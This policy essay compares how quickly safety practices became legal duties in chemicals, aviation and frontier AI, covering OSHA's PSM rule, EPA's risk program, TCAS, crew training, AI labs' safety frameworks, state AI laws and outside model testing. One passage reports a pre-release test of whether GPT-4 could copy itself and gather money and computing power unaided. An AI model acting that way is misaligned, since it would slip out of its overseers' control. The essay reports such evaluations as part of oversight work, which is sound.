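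The employer must document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". Engineering societies and trade associations write many of the codes that describe those practices. Expectations can therefore rise as the codes improve, without OSHA amending the rule, but industry also has considerable influence over what the rule requires.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association praised this approach for making use of industry's ingenuity. Ashland Petroleum told OSHA that some of its own staff had wanted more specific requirements, although the company eventually favoured flexibility. Compliance with a flexible rule is harder to check, because an inspector has to judge whether a hazard analysis is good enough rather than compare the plant with a list of required equipment.

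OSHA also decided not to require employers to report that they had a covered process. It thought this would duplicate reports that other laws already required, and planned to get the locations from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It suggested that small firms order smaller, more frequent shipments to stay below the threshold. A firm that did this would avoid the rule, but it would also have less of the chemical on site that could be released.

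### Did the rule prevent accidents?

OSHA predicted that, after five years, the rule would reduce injuries and illnesses from potentially catastrophic incidents by at least 80%. The evidence was thin. Data from Air Products suggested that a comprehensive programme could reduce accidents and injuries by 97.5%. A safety consultant who had worked with 500 companies reported a median improvement of nearly 75% after three years, but only among those committed to a long-term programme. At a power plant project cited by the budget office, accidents fell by 56%, and OSHA argued that a broader, legally required programme could plausibly add 25 percentage points.

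These results came mostly from organisations that had chosen to run safety programmes, so they are little guide to how a reluctant firm would fare if it did the minimum the law requires. OSHA put the gross cost at $863.5 million a year for the first five years, up from $638 million in its first estimate. It expected benefits such as higher productivity and less property damage to reduce the net cost to about $143.5 million a year.

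Major accidents still happened after the rule took effect. On March 23, 2005, nearly 13 years later, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. Liquid hydrocarbons flowed through a relief valve into a disposal drum and escaped from its stack, which had no flare to burn them off. The resulting explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured about 180. Many of the victims were in or near work trailers close to the stack, according to OECD's *Benefits of Regulation for Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response* (2025).

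The PSM rule already required written startup procedures and hazard analyses that considered the siting of facilities, but it did not specify how far a trailer had to be from a stack. After the Texas City accident, the American Petroleum Institute published a recommended practice on where to put portable buildings, and OSHA began special inspections of refineries, according to Mannan and colleagues. OSHA had also carried out special inspections 20 years earlier, in response to the Institute release. Texas City is better evidence of weak compliance and enforcement than of a missing rule, although a more specific rule might have kept the trailers away from the stack.

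One disaster cannot show whether accidents became rarer, and the available totals are hard to compare. Phillips, Channelview and two other accidents that OSHA listed killed 50 people in the 19 months to May 1991. In *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, Earthjustice, a campaign group that wants stricter rules, counts 113 deaths since 2004 at facilities covered by EPA's programme, or about five a year. It also counts more than 2,800 incidents.

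This apparently large improvement is hard to judge because the earlier figure comes from the run of disasters around the rule's creation, and almost any later period would look better. The two counts also cover different sets of plants. In 1990, Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole said the rule could prevent about 200 deaths a year. That was probably too optimistic, unless smaller accidents were killing far more people than the famous ones.

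OSHA's *Process Safety Management Rulemaking* calls the standard effective but gives no figures, and it acknowledges that major incidents have continued. The FAA had similar trouble showing that crew training prevented crashes. Both agencies issued their mandates without a measurement plan that could later have shown whether the mandates worked.

### EPA's companion rule

The 1990 law made OSHA responsible for protecting workers and EPA responsible for protecting the public and the environment. Congress wanted EPA's first regulations by November 1993, but EPA did not publish its main rule, the Risk Management Program, until June 1996. Facilities then had three years to comply.

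EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) says the prevention duties for facilities in the strictest category are "fundamentally identical" to PSM. EPA's programme also requires facilities to analyse a worst-case release, review their accident history and coordinate emergency plans with local responders. They must send EPA a summary of their plans, so EPA knows where the covered plants are.

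### One rule that barely changed and one that kept changing

The text of the PSM rule barely changed for 30 years. *Update to OSHA's PSM Regulation. Part 1* mentions only minor revisions, such as a more precise definition of flammable liquids and a new name for safety data sheets.

In April 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer facility in West, Texas, killing 15 people. President Obama ordered a review of the chemical safety rules that August, and in December OSHA asked for information on revising its process safety management standard. It consulted small businesses in 2016 and held a public meeting in 2022. Safety+Health's *Trump administration publishes its latest regulatory agenda* reports that by autumn 2024 the revision had gone back from the proposed-rule stage to the stage before it, and that the Trump administration later moved it to the list of long-term actions. According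 to the law firm Orr & Reno (2026), it was still on that list in the agenda published in July 2026, which means that OSHA expected to take no action on it within 12 months.

EPA has rewritten its rule repeatedly, under successive presidents:

- In 2017 it added independent audits after accidents, analysis of root causes and a duty for some facilities to consider safer technology. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) notes that most of the 2017 provisions never took effect.
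- In 2019 it withdrew most of the new prevention duties.
- In 2024 it restored many of them and added others.
- In February 2026 it proposed what Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) calls a "near-complete reversal".

EPA estimates that the 2026 proposal would save about $235 million to $240 million a year. Around $169 million of this would come from no longer requiring facilities to adopt safer technology or other alternatives. EPA would either drop the independent audits immediately or keep a modified version for ten years. It wants to realign its programme with OSHA's rule and remove burdens where no specific data show that the requirements reduce accidental releases.

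That is a reasonable test for an expensive duty, but it is hard to apply to a new one. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* (2026) points out that several of the affected duties are not due to start until May 2027, so they cannot have produced such data yet.

The comment period had closed by August 2026, when Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) forecast a final rule later that year. In late September, Earthjustice was still calling the changes a proposal and campaigning against them. If EPA completes the reversal before May 2027, some of the 2024 duties will disappear before any facility has had to comply with them, as most of the 2017 duties did.

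## Did AI safeguards become standard faster between 2023 and 2026?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. California began requiring the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow one on January 1, 2026, 27 months later. In aviation, crew resource management (CRM) took about 17 years to get from United's first course to the deadline for pilots to be trained.

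Outside testing before a model's release has been slower to become standard, although it started slightly earlier. OpenAI gave an outside group access to its GPT-4 model before releasing it in March 2023. By late 2026, none of the three US states with frontier AI laws required such testing.

### What a framework commits a company to

A developer first names the capabilities that could lead to a disaster, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for each and tests new models against it. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and someone decides whether they are good enough for release. The frameworks mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review written for governments.

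The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, describes how this worked for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Results from tests inside and outside the company went into a report for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which concluded that one version of the model had reached the "High" threshold, so OpenAI needed safeguards before release. Outside testers tried to break those safeguards, and a second report covered the results. OpenAI's leaders may reject the group's advice, but a committee of the board can overrule them.

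The institute compared the five companies' frameworks as they stood in late 2025 and found large differences in who decides. At Anthropic, the decision started with the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", then went to the board and a separate trust. Elon Musk's company xAI did not define how it would decide, and wrote that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified in testing. Neither xAI's framework nor Meta's mentioned audits.

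The developer also decides when a full assessment is necessary. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not need one because the model was not "notably more capable" than its predecessors, although it still ran automated tests. The 1992 US rule on process safety management (PSM) has a comparable exemption for a "replacement in kind". A plant can check whether a new pump qualifies by comparing its specification with the old pump's, but no such specification exists for what a new model can do.

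### From one company to twelve

OpenAI published a draft framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024. Later that month, companies at a government summit in Seoul signed a set of safety commitments. Twenty companies eventually joined, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and three Chinese developers. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they promised to assess their models' risks before release, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

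By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them that year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one from NAVER Cloud, a South Korean company, in 2024 and one from Amazon in 2025. The deadline seems to have helped, since several companies published around the time of the Paris summit. But eight of the 20 signatories had not kept the promise nine months after the deadline.

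None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, though one of them, Z.ai, had a written policy of telling a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The Future of Life Institute also found no framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance has organised a separate safety commitment for Chinese companies, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). So frameworks became common among leading Western developers during 2025, but not across the whole industry.

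### How the law followed

The European Union acted first, though it did not require a framework by name. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, with an extra two years for models that were already on sale. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can use to show they comply. Signatories promise to write a framework, keep it up to date and explain any changes.

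Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the law, much as a European chemical plant could use a method other than the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) if it could persuade an inspector to accept it. The EU's legal duty became law within 11 months of Anthropic's first policy and applied to new models within 23. However, the Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the companies' frameworks cannot have prompted it.

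California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On September 29, 2025, he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, which took effect three months later, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious safety incidents.

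New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December on the understanding that lawmakers would change it, according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). President Trump had just ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It will require large developers to publish and follow a framework from January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

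Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties on frameworks and audits begin in January 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It also reports signs of a consensus that developers should publish frameworks and follow them, even though the federal government opposes state regulation of frontier AI.

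California allowed an unusually short time between signing its AI law and requiring compliance. Airlines had six years to comply after Congress required the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The deadline for pilots under the CRM rule came 27 months after the final rule, which is as long as AI safety frameworks took to go from the first company's policy to California's compliance date.

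### Testing by outsiders

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center check whether the model could copy itself and acquire money and computing power without help. Early experiments suggested that the model could not do so effectively. The testing team later became METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do. In July 2023 seven US companies promised the White House that outsiders as well as their own staff would test models before release.

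Governments then began testing too. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024, and the two institutes published joint tests of a model from each company by the end of that year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

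Outside evaluation of AI models was still uncommon in December 2025, when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it. Only a few developers took part, all of them voluntarily. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and companies often updated a model after the test without inviting evaluators to test it again. Evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Some documents that companies published with new models did not name the evaluators or explain their methods, which made the work hard for others to judge or repeat.

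METR has also begun to check companies' reasoning, which is closer to auditing than testing. In May 2026 it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR (2026) objected especially to a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. The criticism was useful, and Anthropic had allowed METR to make it public. But the review required Anthropic's consent, and a developer that expected a bad review could choose not to ask for one.

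Illinois's new AI act requires an independent audit every year, which no other US jurisdiction does, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework. They don't have to test its models before release, and a company with a weak framework could pass. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had a strong influence (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026)).

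The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them do the work themselves. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by asking signatories to bring in independent evaluators for their most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

### Two AI practices on the seven milestones

The hazard is harder to date for AI than for aviation, because AI has no equivalent of the Grand Canyon collision. The table therefore gives two dates. The first is February 2018, when researchers from several universities and OpenAI published a warning that forecast malicious uses of AI. The second is March 2023, when OpenAI described tests of whether an actual product, GPT-4, could help with weapons or cyberattacks, a danger the company thought serious enough to test for.

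| Milestone | Safety frameworks | Outside testing before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard recognised | 2018 or 2023 | 2018 or 2023 |
| First working version | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Tests of GPT-4, early 2023 |
| First use by a leading firm | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, early 2023 |
| Shared guidance | Seoul commitments, May 2024, then the EU Code, July 2025 | EU Code, July 2025 |
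| Common practice | 2025, mostly outside China | Not yet |
| Legal duty | SB 53, September 2025 | None in the three US state laws |
| Compliance date | January 2026 | None |

September 2023 is an early date for the first working version of a framework, because a framework has not really worked until a model crosses a threshold and the company applies the safeguards it promised. Anthropic first did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. California wrote the duty to have a framework into law four months later. Congress had similarly little experience to go on when it required TCAS, which no airline had yet used in ordinary service.

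### The older and newer practices side by side

The figures below are in years, and most are rounded. The count for CRM starts in the mid-1970s, when NASA researchers were interviewing pilots about mishaps, and ends with the deadline for pilots. The count for HAZOP starts in 1968, when the full method was ready.

| Practice | Hazard to legal duty | Hazard to compliance | First working version to legal duty | First working version to compliance |
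| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS, large US airliners | 31 | 37 | 13 | 19 |
| CRM, large US airlines | 20 | 23 | 17 | 20 |
| HAZOP, Britain | Over 20 | No date for HAZOP itself | 16 | No date for HAZOP itself |
| PSM, United States | 7 | 7 to 12 | No exact start | No exact start |
| AI safety frameworks, California | 2½ to 7½ | 3 to 8 | 2 | 2¼ |
| Outside AI testing, US states | No duty after 4 to 9 | No duty after 4 to 9 | No duty after almost 4 | No duty after almost 4 |

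AI safety frameworks clearly became standard the fastest if we count from the first working version, but the result is less clear if we count from the hazard. Process safety management became law about seven years after the Bhopal disaster, which is slightly less time than AI frameworks took, counted from 2018. But counting from Bhopal makes the chemical industry look faster, because it leaves out the explosion at Flixborough ten years earlier.

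The comparison also depends on which aviation practice is chosen. Counted from first use by a leading firm, AI safety frameworks took 27 months to become standard and CRM took 17 years. TCAS took only three to four years, from the first commercial units entering service in 1990 to the deadline in December 1993. Almost all of the delay for TCAS came before commercial units were available.

### How much of the lead is real?

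Much of the gap in speed between AI and aviation comes from what each had to do. Airlines had to install collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) on thousands of aircraft and train a whole workforce in crew resource management (CRM). An AI developer that already had a safety framework could meet much of California's new duty by checking the framework against the law, publishing it and continuing to follow it.

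The duty also covers few companies. California's main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model above a set amount of computing and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York originally defined large developers by computing alone, then adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Only a handful of firms qualify, and most of them had frameworks before the law passed. The FAA asked for a much bigger change in 2011, when it extended CRM training to small operators, most of which had none. The California legislature's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledge that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks too and that further legislation may then be necessary.

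The legal duty to follow a safety framework adds little because many of the commitments in these frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, some of which came from aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the study partly excuses because AI risk management is so new. Its more serious finding is that many commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

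Companies can also rewrite their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The following month, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Other revisions have made frameworks stricter or extended them to new risks, and a framework that never changed would soon be useless. The EU Code sensibly asks for a published record of what changed and why. Airlines successfully lobbied for a later TCAS deadline, but they could not edit the equipment standard.

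*International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing their models against theft. Security is expensive and hard for outsiders to see, so a law that relies on companies' own documents may be least effective for the most expensive protections.

California and New York also moved quickly partly because their laws required less than earlier proposals. California enacted its law a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. If the lag were measured to the adoption of rules as strict as SB 1047's, it would not yet have ended. New York dropped its audit requirement and, according to Morrison Foerster, cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is also $1 million per violation,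 which is 0.2% of the revenue at which its main requirements begin to apply to a developer.

AI developers' legal duties also vary by place. A developer faces one set in California, a similar set in New York from 2027, audits in Illinois from 2028 and a different system in Europe. No US federal law requires a framework. TCAS, by contrast, had a single national deadline that airlines could not avoid by moving their headquarters. A large developer will probably write one framework that satisfies every state, so this difference may matter less than it appears, at least until a court or Congress overrides the state laws.

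### The case for counting it as a win

The strongest reason to say that AI had a mandate in 2025, even though developers choose their own thresholds, is consistency with the chemical industry, whose 1992 mandate also left the methods to firms. OSHA feared that detailed specifications would freeze technology. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes much the same argument for AI and calls mandatory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

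The state laws also require companies to follow the frameworks they publish. Ignoring a published framework is already illegal in California and will be in New York. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own policy risked little more than embarrassment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. The evidence this produces could then support better rules. Open questions include which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework has to be.

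SB 53 gives AI developers more discretion than PSM gave chemical companies. Congress listed 14 elements that the PSM rule had to contain, and OSHA's inspectors could check a plant against engineering codes that its owner had not written. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must address, but it lets the developer decide what counts as too dangerous and what to do about it. This approach is closer to the White House budget office's rejected idea of letting each firm choose among its duties than to the rule OSHA issued.

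Requirements for AI firms to publish and follow a safety plan seem to have arrived much faster than requirements for crew resource management (CRM) in aviation, and somewhat faster than those for process safety management (PSM) in the chemical industry. There is no evidence yet that AI firms are being made to adopt any particular protection faster. Outside testing is a better guide to this than safety plans are, because it costs money, delays releases and can embarrass the developer. It is still voluntary in the United States after almost four years.

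The laws may still grow stricter. The first TCAS and CRM rules left out cargo aircraft and small operators, and the FAA added them later. Illinois revived the idea of audits only months after New York dropped it. Most of the technology industry opposed the move, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. California was considering further changes by late 2026. If this continues, historians may date the start of the transition to SB 53 and the end to much later.

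### Twenty-seven months in a fast-moving technology

Even a short lag can be long relative to the pace of the technology. Anthropic's best model was Claude 2 when it published its first framework, and it released five more generations (Claude 3, 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5) in the 27 months between then and California's deadline. By contrast, an airliner that joined United's fleet in 1981, when the company began its CRM course, could easily still have been in service when the training became compulsory for pilots in 1998. The courses had changed a good deal by then, but captains still needed to listen to first officers for much the same reasons.

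The number of people exposed also grew much faster for AI than for aviation. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. The number of passengers on US airlines roughly doubled in the 17 years that CRM took to become standard.

Capability is harder to measure than releases or users. One common measure is the length of the coding tasks that a model can complete, counted in the time they take a skilled person. That length had been doubling about every seven months, but a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the recent rate at about every three and a half months. Over 27 months, the slower rate would multiply it by about 15 and the faster rate by about 200. AI companies have concentrated on coding, so both figures probably overstate progress in other work. Even so, a regulator would have learned very little about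 the models of January 2026 from a test designed for those of September 2023.

The pace seems to have increased since then. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying performance data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with the research.

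The estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers also cannot check most of the best evidence, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An outside evaluator can therefore learn a great deal with a company's cooperation but be unable to show the public the basis for its conclusion.

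Anthropic's framework shows how quickly the subject of these documents can change. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Later that week, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the company had already crossed it.

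Requiring companies to follow a document they can revise works better here than requiring them to install equipment would. Google DeepMind promises to update its framework at least once a year, and a company can add a new risk in weeks. But a company can loosen its rules just as quickly, and neither an auditor nor a legislature can work at that speed.

Illinois gives companies almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit duty, which would have been fast in aviation. If AI progress continues at twice its earlier pace, that period will bring as much change as three years did before, or about two years' worth on METR's more cautious figure. The first auditors will examine models that do not exist yet and check them against frameworks that the companies will probably have rewritten by then.

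## Did accidents or regulators set the pace in aviation and chemicals?

The common claim that governments write safety rules only after disasters is about half right for the four older practices. Accidents largely determined when the government acted on airborne collision avoidance (TCAS) and process safety management (PSM), but only once engineers or industry groups had worked out what a rule could require. Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) spread after an accident, though no rule named them. Crew resource management (CRM) spread mainly through airlines' own courses, and the FAA made it compulsory 17 years after the Portland crash.

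### When a disaster leads to a rule

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard theory of how issues reach the US government's agenda. He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems competing for officials' attention, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, including who holds office and what politicians think the public wants. A policy window opens when somebody can join all three, and it usually closes quickly.

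A focusing event, a sudden and visible disaster that moves a known problem onto the political agenda, can open such a window. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term so that researchers could measure it. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster* that the event must be sudden, fairly rare and harmful, must affect a particular place or community, and must become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. A plane crash fits this definition, but a chemical that slowly gives workers cancer does not. Birkland calls such disasters "potential" focusing events because many of them lead to no serious push for change. A single disaster seldom opens a window, according to research that DeLeo and colleagues cite. Windows open more often as experience of a problem builds up.

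Birkland (2019) argues in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that disasters can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but do not create policies by themselves. For example, the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over legislation on cleaning up oil spills, according to his *After Disaster*.

A policy that is already prepared when a disaster happens may not fit it well. The hijackers of September 11, 2001 got weapons past airport screening and broke into cockpits. The first major law that followed, the USA Patriot Act, was a collection of criminal justice measures, many of which the political right had wanted for years. Congress dealt with screening and cockpit doors in other legislation.

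### Four midair collisions, one mandate

Midair collisions in the United States are a useful test of this theory, because much the same accident kept happening while the technology improved.

| Collision | Deaths | Equipment at the time | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | 128 | Nothing practical | Industry research |
| New York, 1960 | 134 | Nothing practical | No equipment mandate |
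| San Diego, 1978 | 144 | A promising design that caused interference in busy airspace | A larger FAA development programme |
| Cerritos, 1986 | 82 | A published standard and trial units | A law within 16 months |

DeLeo and colleagues list severity among the factors that can make a disaster more influential, but the mandate followed the least deadly of these four disasters. The San Diego accident also drew attention. Kingdon interviewed transport specialists over several years, and they mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after San Diego and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago. At that point the government could pay for more development, but it had no finished system to require.

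The best explanation for the difference in 1986 is that TCAS was ready, but patience may also have been running out. Cerritos was the second collision between an airliner and a private aircraft over southern California in eight years.

Once the FAA decided to act, it worked at roughly its normal speed. It announced the mandate in September 1986 and issued the final rule in January 1989, about 28 months later. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001), a study by Congress's auditors, found a median of about two and a half years for 29 significant FAA rules completed between 1995 and 2000. The comparison is rough, because those rules came later and GAO counted from the formal start of each one. Still, it suggests that the Cerritos collision prompted the FAA to start a rule but did little to speed up the rulemaking.

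### Three tests for each practice

For each practice, it helps to ask whether it existed before the accident, whether the accident changed who adopted it, and whether a rule would have come anyway. The last column of the table is a judgement, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the accident.

| Practice and accident | Did it already exist? | Did the accident change who adopted it? | Would a rule have come anyway? |
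| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS, Cerritos (1986) | Nearly, but no commercial units | Yes, all large airliners had to have it | Probably, but later |
| CRM, Portland (1978) | In part | Perhaps, at a few airlines | Probably |
| HAZOP, Flixborough (1974) | Yes, for six years | Yes, many firms outside ICI | No rule required HAZOP by name |
| PSM, Phillips (1989) | Mostly, as industry guidance | Yes, through the rule | Probably, a few years later |

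The Cerritos collision made the FAA abandon its policy of letting airlines choose whether to install TCAS. Some airlines would probably have installed it anyway, as their trade association said, but an airline short of money could have waited years.

The Portland crash had less effect on crew resource management (CRM) training than its fame suggests, because NASA and several airlines were already working on the problem. It may well have mattered at United, whose crew had run out of fuel at Portland and which started its programme just over two years later. When the FAA proposed a rule in 1994, it relied on 24 accidents over a decade, which is closer to the slow build-up of experience that DeLeo and colleagues describe than to a single shock. The 583 deaths at Tenerife in 1977 had not led to a training mandate, but there was hardly any training to mandate then. That was no longer a reason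 to wait by 1989, when the FAA published its guidance, so the last six years of delay were largely the agency's choice.

HAZOP is the clearest case of an accident directly changing behaviour, since few people outside ICI used the company's method until the Flixborough explosion. Other firms would probably have learned it eventually through ICI's subsidiaries and contracts. Britain's general workplace safety bill was already under way before the explosion, but the later rules on major hazards owed more to accidents, including the one at Seveso.

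The Phillips explosion seems to have sped up OSHA's process safety management (PSM) standard, but OSHA had started work on it at least two years earlier. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) dates each OSHA standard from the first public sign that the agency was working on it. It lists October 1986 for PSM, but it also lists a total development time of 4.3 years, which would fit a start in October 1987.

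If the rule had then moved at OSHA's average pace, it would have come out between mid-1994 and mid-1995. It came out in February 1992, so Phillips and the law that followed may have saved about two and a half to three and a half years. This estimate is crude because the time OSHA takes to issue a rule varies enormously. Phillips was also only one of several shocks. An explosion at the PEPCON rocket-fuel chemical plant in Nevada had killed two people and injured 350 in 1988, and explosions at ARCO and BASF plants followed in July 1990, a few months before Congress acted.

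The FAA proposed its TCAS rule in August 1987 and OSHA proposed its PSM rule in July 1990, each four months before Congress ordered one. Because both agencies were already acting, Congress mainly added a deadline and made it harder for them to back down.

### Why rules usually take so long

OSHA completed 58 significant standards between 1981 and 2010. GAO found that they took an average of seven years and nine months, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. That average is an underestimate because it leaves out standards OSHA had not finished, such as one for silica dust that it had been working on since 1997 and was still working on in 2012.

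OSHA spends much of the time gathering evidence. It has to show that workers face a significant risk, and that each affected industry can afford the precautions and has the technology for them. Its staff visit workplaces to collect this evidence, usually only with the employer's permission. Getting approval for an industry survey takes at least a year, and consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. Courts also examine OSHA's evidence more strictly than most other agencies'.

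OSHA's priorities can also change with its leadership, since the official in charge typically stays for about three years and a successor may prefer other projects. In the late 1990s, OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time staff to a new ergonomics standard, instead of the usual five or so. It finished the standard a year after publishing the proposal, but work on other standards suffered, and Congress then struck the ergonomics standard down.

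Even when a disaster makes a rule urgent, an agency may not be legally able to issue it quickly. OSHA has an emergency procedure that lets it issue a temporary standard immediately and replace it within six months. It used this power nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or overturned at least part of five of those standards. In the last case, OSHA estimated that a lower limit on asbestos would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the projection too uncertain. OSHA had not tried again by 2012.

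The FAA's main problem was getting rulemaking started. GAO's 2001 study covered 20 FAA rulemaking projects that Congress had ordered and 12 that the NTSB, the accident investigator, had recommended. Within six months, the FAA had begun about 60% of the congressional projects but only about a third of the NTSB ones. It took at least five years to begin another third of the NTSB projects. Both groups are small, and the NTSB group includes only recommendations that the FAA eventually took up.

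The Washington collision of January 2025 is an extreme example of this kind of delay. ADS-B In, which shows pilots the broadcast positions of other aircraft, was already on the market. According to Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, the board said in 2008 that the technology's benefits "warrant rapid adoption". It asked for the equipment again in 2021, after a midair collision at Ketchikan, Alaska. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026) reports 17 such recommendations since 2006. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to implement them in its finding on the cause of the Washington collision.

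Even the 67 deaths at Washington did not produce a quick law. In February 2026, the Senate's bill failed in the House with 264 votes, under a procedure that required two-thirds approval, according to the trade publication AIN (2026). Reuters' *Lawmakers, air collision victim families urge US House to pass aviation safety* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had raised last-minute concerns. Negotiators announced a compromise in December, more than 22 months after the collision. After Cerritos, Congress had taken 16 months to mandate equipment that was much less ready. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the policy were in place in 2025, but the politics delayed the law.

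### Do deadlines speed regulators up?

Congress or a court had set a time frame for nine of OSHA's 58 standards. According to GAO, those nine took an average of 55 months, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49.

The true effect of a deadline is probably smaller than that gap. For at least three of the nine, Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures, such as inviting public comments. Congress may also tend to set deadlines for work that is already well advanced. For example, it gave OSHA six months to revise a standard that protects health workers from infected needles. OSHA met the deadline, but it had already been working on the revision for about two years when Congress set it.

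Deadlines that apply to everything an agency does seem to work less well. In 1996 Congress told the FAA to finish each significant rule within 16 months of the end of public comments, and the FAA then missed that limit more than half the time. In 1998 it reorganised its rulemaking and set itself a target of publishing a proposal within 450 days of starting a project. Over the next three years 19% of projects were that quick, down from 47% in the three years before.

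A deadline for a single rule can fail as well. OSHA had the advantage of having already proposed its PSM rule and missed its deadline by only about three months, but EPA published its companion rule more than two and a half years late. According to AIN's *GAO* (2026), the FAA is at risk of missing its May 2027 deadline for safety standards on electric aircraft engines because the Trump administration's cuts to the bureaucracy sidelined the advisory committee that Congress had assigned to the work.

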